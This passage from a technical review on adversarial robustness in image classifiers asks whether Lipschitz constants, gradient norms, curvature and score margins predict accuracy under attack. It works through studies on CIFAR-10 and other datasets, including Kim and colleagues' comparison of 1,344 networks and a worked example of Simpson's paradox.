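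The Fisher spectral norm also depends on the scale, but not in a simple way. For the two-class example with w = (3, 4) and g = 0.35, scaling by c gives a norm of p(1 − p) × 25c², where p is the probability of the predicted class. The loss gradient in the table assumes that this class is correct.

| Scale c | Slope of g (ℓ2) | Probability p | Loss gradient (ℓ2) | Fisher norm | Distance to boundary (ℓ2) |
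| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.509 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.587 | 2.07 | 6.06 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.971 | 1.47 | 71 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 500 | almost 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.07 |

An attacker faces the same classifier in all four rows. As c grows, the slope of g rises steadily, but the Fisher norm peaks at about 90 near c = 7 and then falls toward zero, because p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially while c² grows only quadratically. At c = 100, the norm is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the model is almost certain of its answer, but its boundary is exactly as close as before.

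Zhang and colleagues treat high confidence as a sign of robustness. This is reasonable within one model, since a more confident prediction usually has a larger margin, but not when comparing models with different scales. The version of their score that averages the reciprocal of the norm would be about 6 billion for the last row and about 0.17 for the row with c = 1.

Scaling up a model's scores can also make an attack fail. At c = 100, the probability of a wrong answer is so small that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, and the loss gradient that PGD follows becomes zero too. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in which almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the model's scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. Overconfidence can therefore make a model look robust both by its Fisher norm and under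 PGD, which would create a correlation between the two measurements without any real robustness.

AutoAttack's scale-independent loss avoids the problem by dividing the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring other class by another difference between scores, so c cancels out. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that the attack that searches for the smallest successful change is also unaffected by this scaling.

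Stability measures could use a similar correction, either by dividing the margin by the slope, as CLEVER does, or by calibrating the models first. Calibration usually means dividing all of a model's scores by a single number, the temperature, chosen so that the model's confidence matches how often it is right. This removes the arbitrary factor c, but it does not make all models comparable. In Chiron and colleagues' experiments, a network trained with a Lipschitz limit of 1 needed its scores multiplied by about 1.85 to be calibrated, while a network trained with a limit of about 32 needed no correction. After calibration, their limits still differed by a factor of 17. They attribute this mainly to the first network's much lower accuracy. A model that is often wrong must be less confident to be calibrated, so calibration may make inaccurate models look more stable.

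### Accurate and stable classifiers exist

The constant classifier might suggest that stability always comes at the expense of accuracy. Yang and colleagues prove that it need not, provided that the classes are far enough apart. They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and they construct a classifier for it. The score for class i is

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest point of class i) / r,

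and the prediction is the class with the lowest score. Moving x by some distance changes its distance to any class by at most that much, so no score changes faster than 1/r. At an input of class y, the score for y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. After a change smaller than r, the score for y is still below 1 and the others are still above 1, so the prediction stays correct. The classifier has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy for every attack smaller than r. This is the margin condition again: the gap is at least 2 and changes at a rate of at most 2/r, which gives a safe distance of r.

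Real images from different classes seem to be far enough apart for the theorem to apply. It requires a separation of only 2ε, or about 0.063 for the usual attack. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, and no test image is closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. Yang and colleagues found similar results for three other datasets, after excluding a few duplicate or very noisy images.

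However, these measurements cover particular images, while the theorem requires the distance to every possible image in each class. A new picture of a cat could be far from every training image of a dog and still be closer to one of them than to any training image of a cat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separated samples do not guarantee perfect accuracy on new images, and leave open how to train such a classifier.

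Even with perfect knowledge of the classes, we could not use the theorem to rank trained models. It establishes that at least one classifier is accurate, locally stable and robust. Other classifiers, such as the constant one, can be just as stable and still misclassify most images, and a less stable classifier can be more robust if its margins are larger. The theorem does refute the argument that a robust classifier must be inaccurate on well-separated data.

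Training is also not guaranteed to find the robust classifier. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) studies two-layer networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For datasets whose points are almost at right angles to one another, it proves that robust networks exist, but that successful training ends at a network where very small changes can flip the output for every example. *Feature Averaging* (2024) finds a smaller gap for data that fall into k clusters, where gradient descent ends at a network less robust than the best known one by a factor proportional to √k. Both results are for simple networks and artificial data, but they show that a stable, accurate solution can exist without training finding it.

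### What a single gradient misses

The margin condition needs the steepest slope in the whole region, and many papers use the slope at the image instead. The usual justification is a Taylor expansion of the loss ℓ:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The gradient term is the first-order approximation. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. A gradient norm leaves out this curvature term.

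Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, work out how much the curvature matters for two classes. The prediction flips once the loss reaches log 2, or about 0.69, where the correct class has a probability of one half. Let s be the rise in loss needed to get there, G the ℓ2 norm of the gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue of H. If the expansion is accurate, the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of at least

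(G/ν) · (√(1 + 2νs/G²) − 1),

and at exactly this distance if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. As ν approaches zero, the expression approaches s/G, the first-order answer.

Suppose the loss must rise by s = 0.5 to reach the decision boundary in each of two models, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.82 for the correct class. The first model has G = 1 and no curvature, so its boundary is 0.5 away. The second has G = 0.1 and ν = 100. By its gradient, the second is ten times more stable, and the first-order estimate puts its boundary 5 away. Including the curvature term puts the boundary 0.099 away, about a fifth of the first model's distance.

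Experiments on real networks show equally serious errors. A one-step attack moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction given by the gradient at the image, so it works well only if that gradient remains a good guide over the whole distance. On an ordinary ResNet-18 with ε = 4/255, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 38.0% accuracy under a one-step attack and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After they fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The gradient was therefore a much better guide for the adversarially trained network than for the ordinary one, so a gradient-based score is likely to overstate the robustness of ordinary networks relative to adversarially trained ones.

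Adding a curvature measure to the gradient norm is difficult because a ReLU network's output scores are piecewise linear. Their second derivatives are zero at almost every image, and the scores bend only at kinks some distance away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore estimate curvature by comparing gradients at two points a set distance apart.

Curvature has the same scale problem. Multiplying a function by a constant multiplies its Hessian too, so *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) divides the Hessian's norm by the gradient's norm. This removes the effect of a constant factor in the loss, but a factor in the scores doesn't simply multiply the loss. For the linear example with w = (3, 4), the normalized curvature is 5cp, which rises from 2.9 at c = 1 to about 49 at c = 10, although the distance to the boundary stays the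 same. The scores have no curvature here, so all of it comes from the loss function.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, avoid second derivatives by measuring the error of the first-order approximation directly. Their quantity γ is the largest gap, over all allowed input changes δ, between the true loss and the loss predicted from the gradient. The change in loss therefore cannot exceed |∇ℓ(x) · δ| + γ. They measured γ on CIFAR-10 for wide residual networks adversarially trained with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10, many times the loss of 0.69 below which a prediction is certain to be correct. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1, and the gradient predicted the loss fairly well.

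A small gradient norm is therefore good evidence of a stable loss only if γ is also small. Finding γ requires searching the whole region. Qin and colleagues used 50 steps of PGD for this search, more than in many of the attacks used to measure robust accuracy.

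## Does stability track robustness when only one thing varies?

In 2020, Yang and colleagues compared networks that shared an architecture and differed only in which of ten versions of training they received. One was ordinary training, and two added penalties to it. Gradient regularization penalises a steep loss, and locally linear regularization, from Qin and colleagues, also penalises the error of the loss's first-order approximation. The other seven versions used adversarial inputs: standard adversarial training, TRADES at three strengths β, and robust self-training, which adds the loss on clean images to the loss on attacked ones, at three weights λ.

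For each network, they measured the empirical local Lipschitz constant and the accuracy under ten steps of PGD. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a WideResNet-40-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255:

| Training | Local Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 425.71 | 93.81% | 0.00% |
| Gradient regularization | 28.53 | 80.74% | 21.32% |
| Locally linear regularization | 94.68 | 91.44% | 22.05% |
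| Robust self-training, λ = 0.5 | 20.67 | 85.11% | 39.58% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 1 | 23.15 | 84.61% | 40.89% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 23.80 | 83.87% | 41.75% |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 83.51% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.01 | 84.96% | 43.66% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.42 | 85.55% | 46.63% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 | 84.46% | 48.58% |

The ordinary network has by far the highest constant and fails on every attacked image, while the network with the lowest constant is the most robust. Between these extremes, the relationship is much weaker. Gradient regularization and TRADES at β = 1 give almost the same constant, but the TRADES network is twice as robust. Robust self-training at λ = 0.5 has the second-lowest constant but the lowest robust accuracy of the seven networks that trained on adversarial inputs.

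Yang and colleagues ran the same comparison on three other datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes of photographs). Calculating Kendall's τ from their published values, with a positive sign when the more stable network is more robust, gives:

| Dataset and network | τ, all ten networks | τ, the seven trained on adversarial inputs |
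| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, smaller network | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| MNIST, larger network | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| SVHN | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | −0.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The SVHN row uses a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn, and the others use PGD.

The first column is higher because it includes the three networks that were not trained on adversarial inputs. In pairs with at least one of those three, the network with the lower constant is more robust in 116 of 120 cases. In pairs of two adversarially trained networks, this is true in only 65 of 105 cases, and guessing would get about half right. Yang and colleagues describe the constant as "mostly correlated" with robust accuracy. That is a fair description when adversarially trained networks are compared with the other three, but the constant is a poor guide to which adversarially trained network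 is most robust.

One of the four exceptions is due to a weak attack. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, locally linear regularization has slightly higher robust accuracy than gradient regularization, although its constant is three times as high. Under the stronger attack, robust accuracy falls to 14.58% for locally linear regularization and only to 19.15% for gradient regularization, the order expected from their constants.

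The smoothest network was not the most robust in two of the five comparisons. On Restricted ImageNet the shortfall is negligible: TRADES at β = 6 has the lowest constant, 201, and trails the best network by 0.15 percentage points, or about 15 test images. On MNIST with the smaller network, the gap is larger:

| Smaller MNIST network | Local Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
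| TRADES, β = 6 | 2.87 | 97.54% | 93.68% |
| Adversarial training | 8.84 | 99.31% | 97.21% |

Lower clean accuracy explains only half of this gap. The attack also lowers the TRADES network's accuracy by 3.9 points and the other network's by only 2.1, even though the TRADES network's constant is a third of the other's. This is probably because a strong TRADES penalty flattens the scores so much that the margins shrink faster than the slopes.

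### Adding dropout to the same training method

A more tightly controlled test in the same paper gives much better support for stability as a predictor of robustness. Dropout switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. Yang and colleagues added it to four of the adversarial methods on both SVHN and CIFAR-10, giving eight before-and-after comparisons. In all eight, robust accuracy and the constant moved in opposite directions.

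On SVHN, for example, dropout lowered the constant of TRADES at β = 3 from 10.15 to 4.99, and robust accuracy rose from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the constant of standard adversarial training from 26.23 to 31.59, and robust accuracy fell from 43.51% to 43.07%. Clean accuracy rose there from 83.51% to 85.20%, so it would have wrongly predicted a gain in robust accuracy. If the constant and robust accuracy were unrelated, the chance of all eight comparisons agreeing would be 1 in 256. However, some of the changes are small, and Yang and colleagues trained each network only once.

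When only the strength of the training method varies, stability tracks robustness for TRADES but not for robust self-training. As β rises from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10, TRADES networks become both more stable and more robust. As λ rises from 0.5 to 2, robust self-training networks become more robust but slightly less stable. TRADES penalises changes in the output directly, whereas robust self-training penalises only wrong answers under attack, so it can gain robustness through larger margins instead.

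The seven defended networks are now dated, so the weak correlation among them may not carry over to current models. They overfitted severely, with standard adversarial training reaching about 93% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 43.5% on the test images. Later training recipes limit this overfitting, and robust accuracy has risen a great deal. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists an existing CIFAR-10 model at 74.1% under a stronger attack than PGD. Seven networks is also a very small sample, and Kim and colleagues later compared more than a thousand.

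### Wider networks

Wu and colleagues kept the training method fixed and varied the number of filters in each layer, or width, of a WideResNet-34. They trained it with TRADES on CIFAR-10 three times at each width factor (1, 5 and 10) and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. The original TRADES paper used a stability penalty of strength 6. Wu and colleagues call this strength λ and also tried values up to 21. The last two columns are calculated from the other three, using the fact that robust inputs are those that are both correct and stable.

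| λ | Width | Clean accuracy | Prediction stability | Robust accuracy | Correct predictions that are stable | Wrong predictions that are stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 63% | 91% |
| 6 | 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 64% | 89% |
| 6 | 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 64% | 87% |
| 18 | 1 | 70.13% | 74.63% | 47.02% | 67% | 92% |
| 18 | 5 | 79.97% | 73.77% | 55.43% | 69% | 92% |
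| 18 | 10 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% | 69% | 88% |

At either λ, stability falls steadily as the network gets wider, while clean accuracy rises. Robust accuracy mostly follows clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested three widths in each of 11 settings, six with TRADES and five with a version of standard adversarial training. This gives 33 pairs of networks that share a setting but differ in width. The more stable network is more robust in only six pairs, while the network with higher clean accuracy is more robust in 28. The narrow network at λ = 21 is the most stable of all 33 networks, with 75.17% stability, and also the least robust, with 46.26% robust accuracy.

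The last two columns show why stability tracks robustness so poorly here. From width 1 to width 5 at λ = 6, the share of images with a stable, correct prediction rises by 6.6 points, and the share with a stable, wrong prediction falls by 7.7 points. Total stability drops by about one point because the wider network makes fewer mistakes, even though its correct predictions are no less stable. With standard adversarial training at the usual setting, however, the share of correct predictions that are stable falls from 62% at width 1 to 59% at widths 5 and 10.

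Around 90% of wrong predictions are stable, which is surprising because mistakes ought to lie closer to a class boundary than correct answers. The attack might explain this, since Wu and colleagues report all three measures under PGD, which normally pushes an image away from its true class. If the image is already misclassified, this push will usually leave the wrong answer in place, so the prediction counts as stable even if another small change would have flipped it. Attacking the model's own prediction would avoid this problem. If Wu and colleagues didn't do this, their figures overstate the stability of the narrow networks, which make the most mistakes.

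They have other evidence that wider networks are less stable. During training, the steepest loss gradient they found near the images was generally larger for wider networks. They also prove that for a simplified network close to its starting weights, the gradient grows at most in proportion to the square root of the width. They use this to explain their results, but an upper bound doesn't show that the gradient actually grows with width.

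The advantage of width 5 over width 10 at λ = 6 is only 0.27 points, less than the variation of 0.39 that Wu and colleagues report for the wider network, and it disappears under every other attack they tried. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, for example, width 10 has 54.02% robust accuracy and width 5 has 53.14%. A stronger penalty gives the wider network a clear lead under PGD too, and the best λ rises with width, from 9 to 12 to 18. Wu and colleagues used this pattern to design a method that adjusts λ automatically. It raised the accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack to 54.73%, from 53.08% for the original TRADES model.

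### Does width raise or lower stability?

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, seem to find the opposite: their networks become more stable as they get wider. They define class stability as the average ℓ2 distance from an image to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. They also use a normalized measure, which divides the average score margin by an estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10, both measures rose with width in fully connected networks with 128 to 2,048 units per layer. Class stability also rose in convolutional networks.

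The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Wu and colleagues report slopes and the share of predictions that survive a fixed attack, while von Berg and colleagues report distances. A wider network can have a steeper slope and still have its boundary farther from the inputs, if its margins are large enough to offset the slope. The average distance can also rise while fewer images are safe at a given ε.

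The studies also trained their networks differently. Von Berg and colleagues used ordinary training and continued until each network classified at least 99% of its training images correctly. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, a network that fits noisy training labels this closely can be stable only if it has on the order of n × d parameters, for n training images with d input values each. For CIFAR-10 this is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, ignoring constants. A small network has to bend its boundary tightly around the training images to fit them all, while a larger network can fit them with a smoother boundary. Wu and colleagues instead trained their networks to balance accuracy against a stability penalty, and at the same λ the wider networks were more accurate and less stable.

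Of the two papers, only Wu and colleagues' bears directly on robust accuracy. Von Berg and colleagues compare stability with clean test accuracy, which was only around 50% for their fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. They do not report accuracy under a fixed attack, and ordinarily trained networks usually have almost no accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255. Their average distances also may not be lower bounds. They call the distances conservative lower bounds because they record a distance of 2 whenever no attack succeeds within that radius, which lowers the average, but an attack that misses the closest adversarial example raises it.

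### Concentrated weights and a less sensitive output layer

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, differences in clean accuracy outweighed differences in stability. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) encouraged networks to concentrate their weights in a few neurons, or in a few directions of each weight matrix, which can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. Such a network is easy to compress because deleting the other neurons or directions does little harm. But it also amplifies some input changes much more than others, and an attacker can search for those changes.

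To measure this sensitivity, they trained small networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and varied how concentrated the weights were. They attacked 1,000 test images and divided the change in each network's internal representation by the size of the change to the image. The average of this ratio closely followed a theoretical upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. A robustness bound built from that constant had a correlation of 0.947 with the amount by which the attack raised the loss. The robustness bound was about ten times too high, but this doesn't matter for ranking networks. The experiment supports a link between sensitivity and vulnerability within one architecture, though it measures vulnerability by loss rather than robust accuracy. Computing the sensitivity ratio also requires running the attack, so the ratio cannot replace the attack.

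The effect on robust accuracy can be large. When Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a Swin Transformer (a type of vision transformer) on SVHN with an increasingly strong penalty of this kind, its clean accuracy fell only from 88.9% to 87.5%, but its robust accuracy fell from 38.4% to 8.3% at a quarter of the usual ε. The robust accuracy of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 fell from 38.3% to 11.1%, while its clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 82.9%. Adversarial training made networks more robust overall but did not remove the effect. In the Swin case, clean accuracy would barely have revealed the loss of robustness. A stability measure might have revealed it, but Barsbey and colleagues report the sensitivity ratio only for the small digit networks.

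*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) changes only the last layer. The standard output layer multiplies the network's internal features by a set of weights for each class. The paper replaces this with a layer that scores each class by the ℓ2 distance from the features to that class's centre. It shows that the same change in the features usually causes a smaller relative change in the distance than in the standard score, especially when there are many features. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model, switching to the distance layer raised accuracy under a gradient attack by 4.6 points.

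On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the less sensitive layer lowered accuracy. When the distance rule replaced the usual layer of a robust model without the paper's other additions, clean accuracy fell from 78.5% to 76.5% and robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%. The paper's explanation is that a layer that responds less to an attacker's changes also responds less to real differences between classes. The paper's measure of sensitivity has the same weakness as a slope without a margin, because it leaves out how close the prediction is to changing. If an image's features are 10 units from the right centre and 10.1 from a wrong one, a change of just over 1% in one distance is enough to flip the prediction.

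The paper's full method mixes both kinds of layer and raises robust accuracy to 60.6% on the same ImageNet model, with clean accuracy at 78.0%. This interferes with the gradients that attacks rely on, so the evaluation also includes attacks on smoother stand-ins for the model and an attack that doesn't use gradients. The 4.6-point gain on CIFAR-100 is weaker evidence because it comes from a single gradient attack.

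### Finding the vulnerable inputs of one model

Stability predicts robustness best when the model is fixed and only the input varies. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's score margin can identify the images whose predicted class an attacker could change. The margin is the gap between the model's two highest scores, so computing it requires no label and only one ordinary run of the model.

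The method depends on a condition they call margin consistency, which means that whenever one image has a larger score margin than another, it is also farther from the decision boundary. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a margin threshold to separate vulnerable images from safe ones perfectly at every ε. If two images violate it, no threshold classifies both correctly when ε is between their distances to the boundary.

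The experiment covered 32 adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It used an attack that searches for the smallest successful change to estimate each test image's distance to the boundary. No model met the condition perfectly, which would require a τ of 1 between margins and distances, but 30 of the 32 had a τ between 0.68 and 0.85. For each of those 30, at least 84% of image pairs had the same order by margin as by distance. The 30 include three vision transformers, at 0.71, 0.75 and 0.81, so the result is not limited to convolutional networks.

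This is accurate enough to be useful for screening. For the 30 models, a threshold set to catch 95% of the images that are vulnerable at ε = 8/255 wrongly flags between 12% and 33% of safe images. For the other two models, with τ of 0.28 and 0.43, it wrongly flags about 83% of safe images, which makes the warning nearly useless.

The score margin works because an image's distance to the decision boundary is roughly its margin divided by the slope of the score gap. If the slope is similar around all of a model's images, ranking them by margin also ranks them by distance. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that robust networks roughly preserve distances when they turn an image into internal features. A low Lipschitz constant would not be enough to guarantee the right ranking. If the constant for the score gap is 10, an image at a distance of 0.05 can have any margin up to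 0.5, and one at 0.1 any margin up to 1. Their margins could be 0.4 and 0.2, which would rank the more vulnerable image as safer.

Both exceptions come from training methods that directly maximise the distance to the boundary. Such training might change the distances without changing the scores to match, but two cases are not enough to establish a cause. For these two models, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network that uses the internal features to predict the distance, using 5,000 training images with estimated distances. This raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62, still below the values for the other 30 models.

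A model's robustness is unrelated to how well the margin ranks its images. A CIFAR-100 model with 18.95% robust accuracy has a τ of 0.83, while one of the two exceptions has 63.89% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The threshold also has to be set separately for each model because the scale of the scores can differ.

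## How strong is the correlation across more than a thousand models?

Kim and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10. Across all of them, the empirical local Lipschitz constant has a Kendall's τ of −0.40 with robust accuracy, so the more stable of two networks is also more robust about 70% of the time. That is clearly better than chance, but the networks are closely related, and the constant is much worse at predicting a network's robust accuracy than at ranking two networks.

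### How Kim and colleagues built their collection

They combined eight training choices in every way. The architecture was a ResNet18, a WideResNet-28-10 or a WideResNet-34-10. The training method was ordinary training, standard adversarial training, TRADES or MART, another variant of adversarial training. The three adversarial methods used one or ten attack steps per training image. The batch size was 32, 64, 128 or 256. The other four choices were whether to use random crops and flips, extra images, early stopping, and adversarial weight perturbation, which trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly.

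Ordinary training has no attack steps, so training method and attack steps together give seven combinations, for a total of 3 × 7 × 4 × 2⁴ = 1,344 networks. Of these, 192 had ordinary training.

Robust accuracy here is accuracy under ten steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, measured on both the training and test images. Some networks reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but none exceeded 65% on the test images.

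The stability measures were computed only on the training images. This is normal in research on generalization, which looks for ways to predict test performance from training data, but it is an odd choice for anyone who wants a substitute for attacks that takes less computation. Running the ten-step search for the Lipschitz constant on 50,000 training images takes five times as many steps as attacking the 10,000 test images with ten-step PGD. A practical score would have to use far fewer images. A network may also be more stable on its training images than on new ones, which would make its score too favorable.

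### The gap is a different target from robust accuracy

Most of Kim and colleagues' paper is about the robust generalization gap, which is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images. They report correlations with test robust accuracy only in an appendix. Networks can rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Yang and colleagues' network with standard adversarial training, which overfitted severely, had a gap of about 50 points. An ordinary network that fails on every attacked image has a gap of zero, so it ranks better by the gap despite having no robust accuracy.

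These are the τ values for both targets, along with the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which the more stable network (or the one with the larger margin, lower loss or more parameters) has higher test robust accuracy.

| Measure, on training images | τ with the gap | τ with test robust accuracy | Pairs ordered as expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | −0.03 | 0.02 | 51% |
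| Product of layer norms | −0.13 | −0.15 | 58% |
| Input-gradient norm of the loss | −0.42 | −0.17 | 59% |
| Local Lipschitz constant | −0.23 | −0.40 | 70% |
| Maximum KL divergence | −0.45 | −0.45 | 73% |
| Average margin, unmodified images | 0.24 | −0.14 | 43% |
| Average margin under attack | 0.79 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Average loss under attack | −0.78 | −0.58 | 79% |

KL divergence has the same τ with both targets, but the practical meanings are opposite: more stable networks tend to have higher test robust accuracy, which is good, and larger gaps, which sounds bad. Both can be true because training robust accuracy is the sum of test robust accuracy and the gap. A network that holds up well on its training images will usually hold up somewhat better on the test images too, but not by as much, so its gap is larger. Kim and colleagues correctly conclude from the first column that smoothness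 does not guarantee a small gap. That doesn't count against smoothness as a sign of robust accuracy, and they also say that the Lipschitz constant predicts robust accuracy better than it predicts the gap.

A τ of −0.40 means that the network with the lower Lipschitz constant is the more robust one in about 630,000 pairs and the less robust one in about 270,000. Choosing the network with the lower constant from a random pair in this collection would therefore be wrong three times in ten.

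The input-gradient norm predicts robust accuracy less well, probably because it also depends on the network's confidence. Ordinary networks are usually very confident about their training images, so they look stable even though they have almost no robust accuracy. When Kim and colleagues measured the norm at attacked images, where such a network is confidently wrong, the correlation strengthened from τ = −0.17 to −0.38.

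The product of layer norms, the crude upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, is barely better than guessing.

### Margins under attack

The strongest correlations in the table come from measures that already include an attack. The margin under attack is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable incorrect class, after PGD has modified the image. It is positive exactly when the attack fails, so its average over the training images comes close to measuring training robust accuracy. The τ of 0.60 therefore mostly shows that networks that resist PGD on training images also tend to resist it on test images. Computing the average margin requires attacking the training set, while attacking the test set gives the robust accuracy directly.

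Without the attack, the average margin ranks the networks slightly worse than chance. Ngnawé and colleagues, by contrast, found that within one robust model, the margin on an unmodified image is a good guide to whether that image is vulnerable. They measured margins between raw scores, while Kim and colleagues used probabilities, but the main difference is that they compared images within one model and Kim and colleagues compared models. A larger margin within one model usually means that the image is farther from the boundary, but a model with a larger average margin than another may only be more confident, and ordinary training produces very confident networks.

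A high τ can also have a trivial cause. Kim and colleagues measured how much random noise a network's weights can absorb before its error rises by 10 percentage points, and took the reciprocal. On attacked images, this measure has a τ of 0.61 with test robust accuracy, higher than any input-stability measure. But a network that already fails on nearly every attacked image cannot get 10 points worse, so it appears to tolerate any amount of noise and gets a very low value. Kim and colleagues say this separation between robust and non-robust networks explains why the measure correlates well with the gap.

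### Varying or fixing one training choice

A single τ for the whole collection mixes very different kinds of comparisons, so Kim and colleagues also calculated two conditional statistics. They took the first, ψ, from *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), which studied ordinary networks with seven training choices. ψ shows how well a measure ranks networks that differ in only one choice. For architecture, it is the average τ across groups of networks that match on every other choice.

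Their own statistic, π, works the other way round. To calculate π for architecture, one finds τ among all the ResNet18 networks, then among all the WideResNet-28-10 networks and all the WideResNet-34-10 networks, and averages the three values. It shows how well a measure ranks networks that share one option but may differ in everything else. For the local Lipschitz constant and test robust accuracy, the averages and standard deviations are:

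| Training choice | Only this choice varies (ψ) | This choice is fixed (π) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | −0.46 ± 0.49 | −0.39 ± 0.03 |
| Training method | −0.44 ± 0.44 | −0.45 ± 0.15 |
| Attack steps in training | −0.70 ± 0.72 | −0.40 ± 0.27 |
| Weight perturbation | −0.58 ± 0.56 | −0.38 ± 0.06 |
| Batch size | −0.32 ± 0.44 | −0.40 ± 0.03 |
| Crops and flips | −0.28 ± 0.65 | −0.43 ± 0.01 |
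| Extra images | −0.33 ± 0.69 | −0.40 ± 0.03 |
| Early stopping | −0.64 ± 0.49 | −0.31 ± 0.31 |

The ψ for architecture is the study's closest comparison between designs. Its average of −0.46 means that when two networks have the same training but different architectures, the more stable one is more robust in about 73% of pairs. The standard deviation of 0.49 is as large as the average, so the order must be reversed in some groups. Part of this spread is unavoidable because each group has only three networks, and so three pairs. One reversed pair moves τ from −1 to −0.33, and a second moves it to 0.33.

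This result seems to support stability as a predictor of robustness more than the experiments of Wu and colleagues do. In those experiments, the more stable of two networks with different widths was usually less robust. One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues' narrowest networks were very small and lost a lot of clean accuracy. A ResNet18 is much larger, so clean accuracy probably varies less among Kim and colleagues' three architectures and is less likely to outweigh stability. The two studies also used different measures, and Kim and colleagues used training images.

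Stability predicts robustness best when two networks differ only in the number of attack steps used in training. In these pairs, the network with the lower Lipschitz constant is more robust about 85% of the time, and the one with the lower KL divergence about 97% of the time. One-step adversarial training sometimes collapses and leaves a network that resists the one-step attack but not PGD, and a difference this large should be easy to detect. When the networks differ only in batch size, the use of crops and flips, or the use of extra images, the Lipschitz constant identifies the more robust network in only about two-thirds of pairs.

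The correlation is nearly the same with the architecture fixed (π = −0.39) as it is overall (τ = −0.40), and it varies by only 0.03 across the three architectures. So differences between architectures do not explain the overall correlation, and mixing these three does not weaken it. This could easily be because the three architectures are so similar.

Early stopping matters more. There are only two options, with it and without it, so an average of −0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.31 imply that τ is close to zero for one and between −0.5 and −0.6 for the other. The published averages don't show which option has which value. The number of attack steps produces a similar split. So in about half of the collection, the Lipschitz constant may barely predict which network is more robust, even though the overall figure is −0.40.

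### Simpson's paradox

A correlation that holds within every group can disappear or reverse when the groups are combined, which is known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose one training recipe produces networks with Lipschitz constants of 10, 15 and 20 and robust accuracies of 48%, 46% and 44%. Another produces networks with constants of 30, 35 and 40 and robust accuracies of 56%, 54% and 52%. Within each recipe, the more stable network is always more robust, so τ is −1. But in all nine pairs with one network from each recipe, the less stable network is more robust. Across all 15 pairs, τ is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2, the opposite sign from τ within each recipe.

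The paradox occurs with real networks. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) examined the networks from a competition to predict ordinary test accuracy. In one of the two tasks, a measure based on the weights, called Alpha, fell as accuracy rose within each subgroup of networks, as theory predicts, but rose with accuracy when the subgroups were combined. A second measure, based on the spectral norms of the weight matrices (which also make up the crude Lipschitz bound), agreed with theory only in the combined data.

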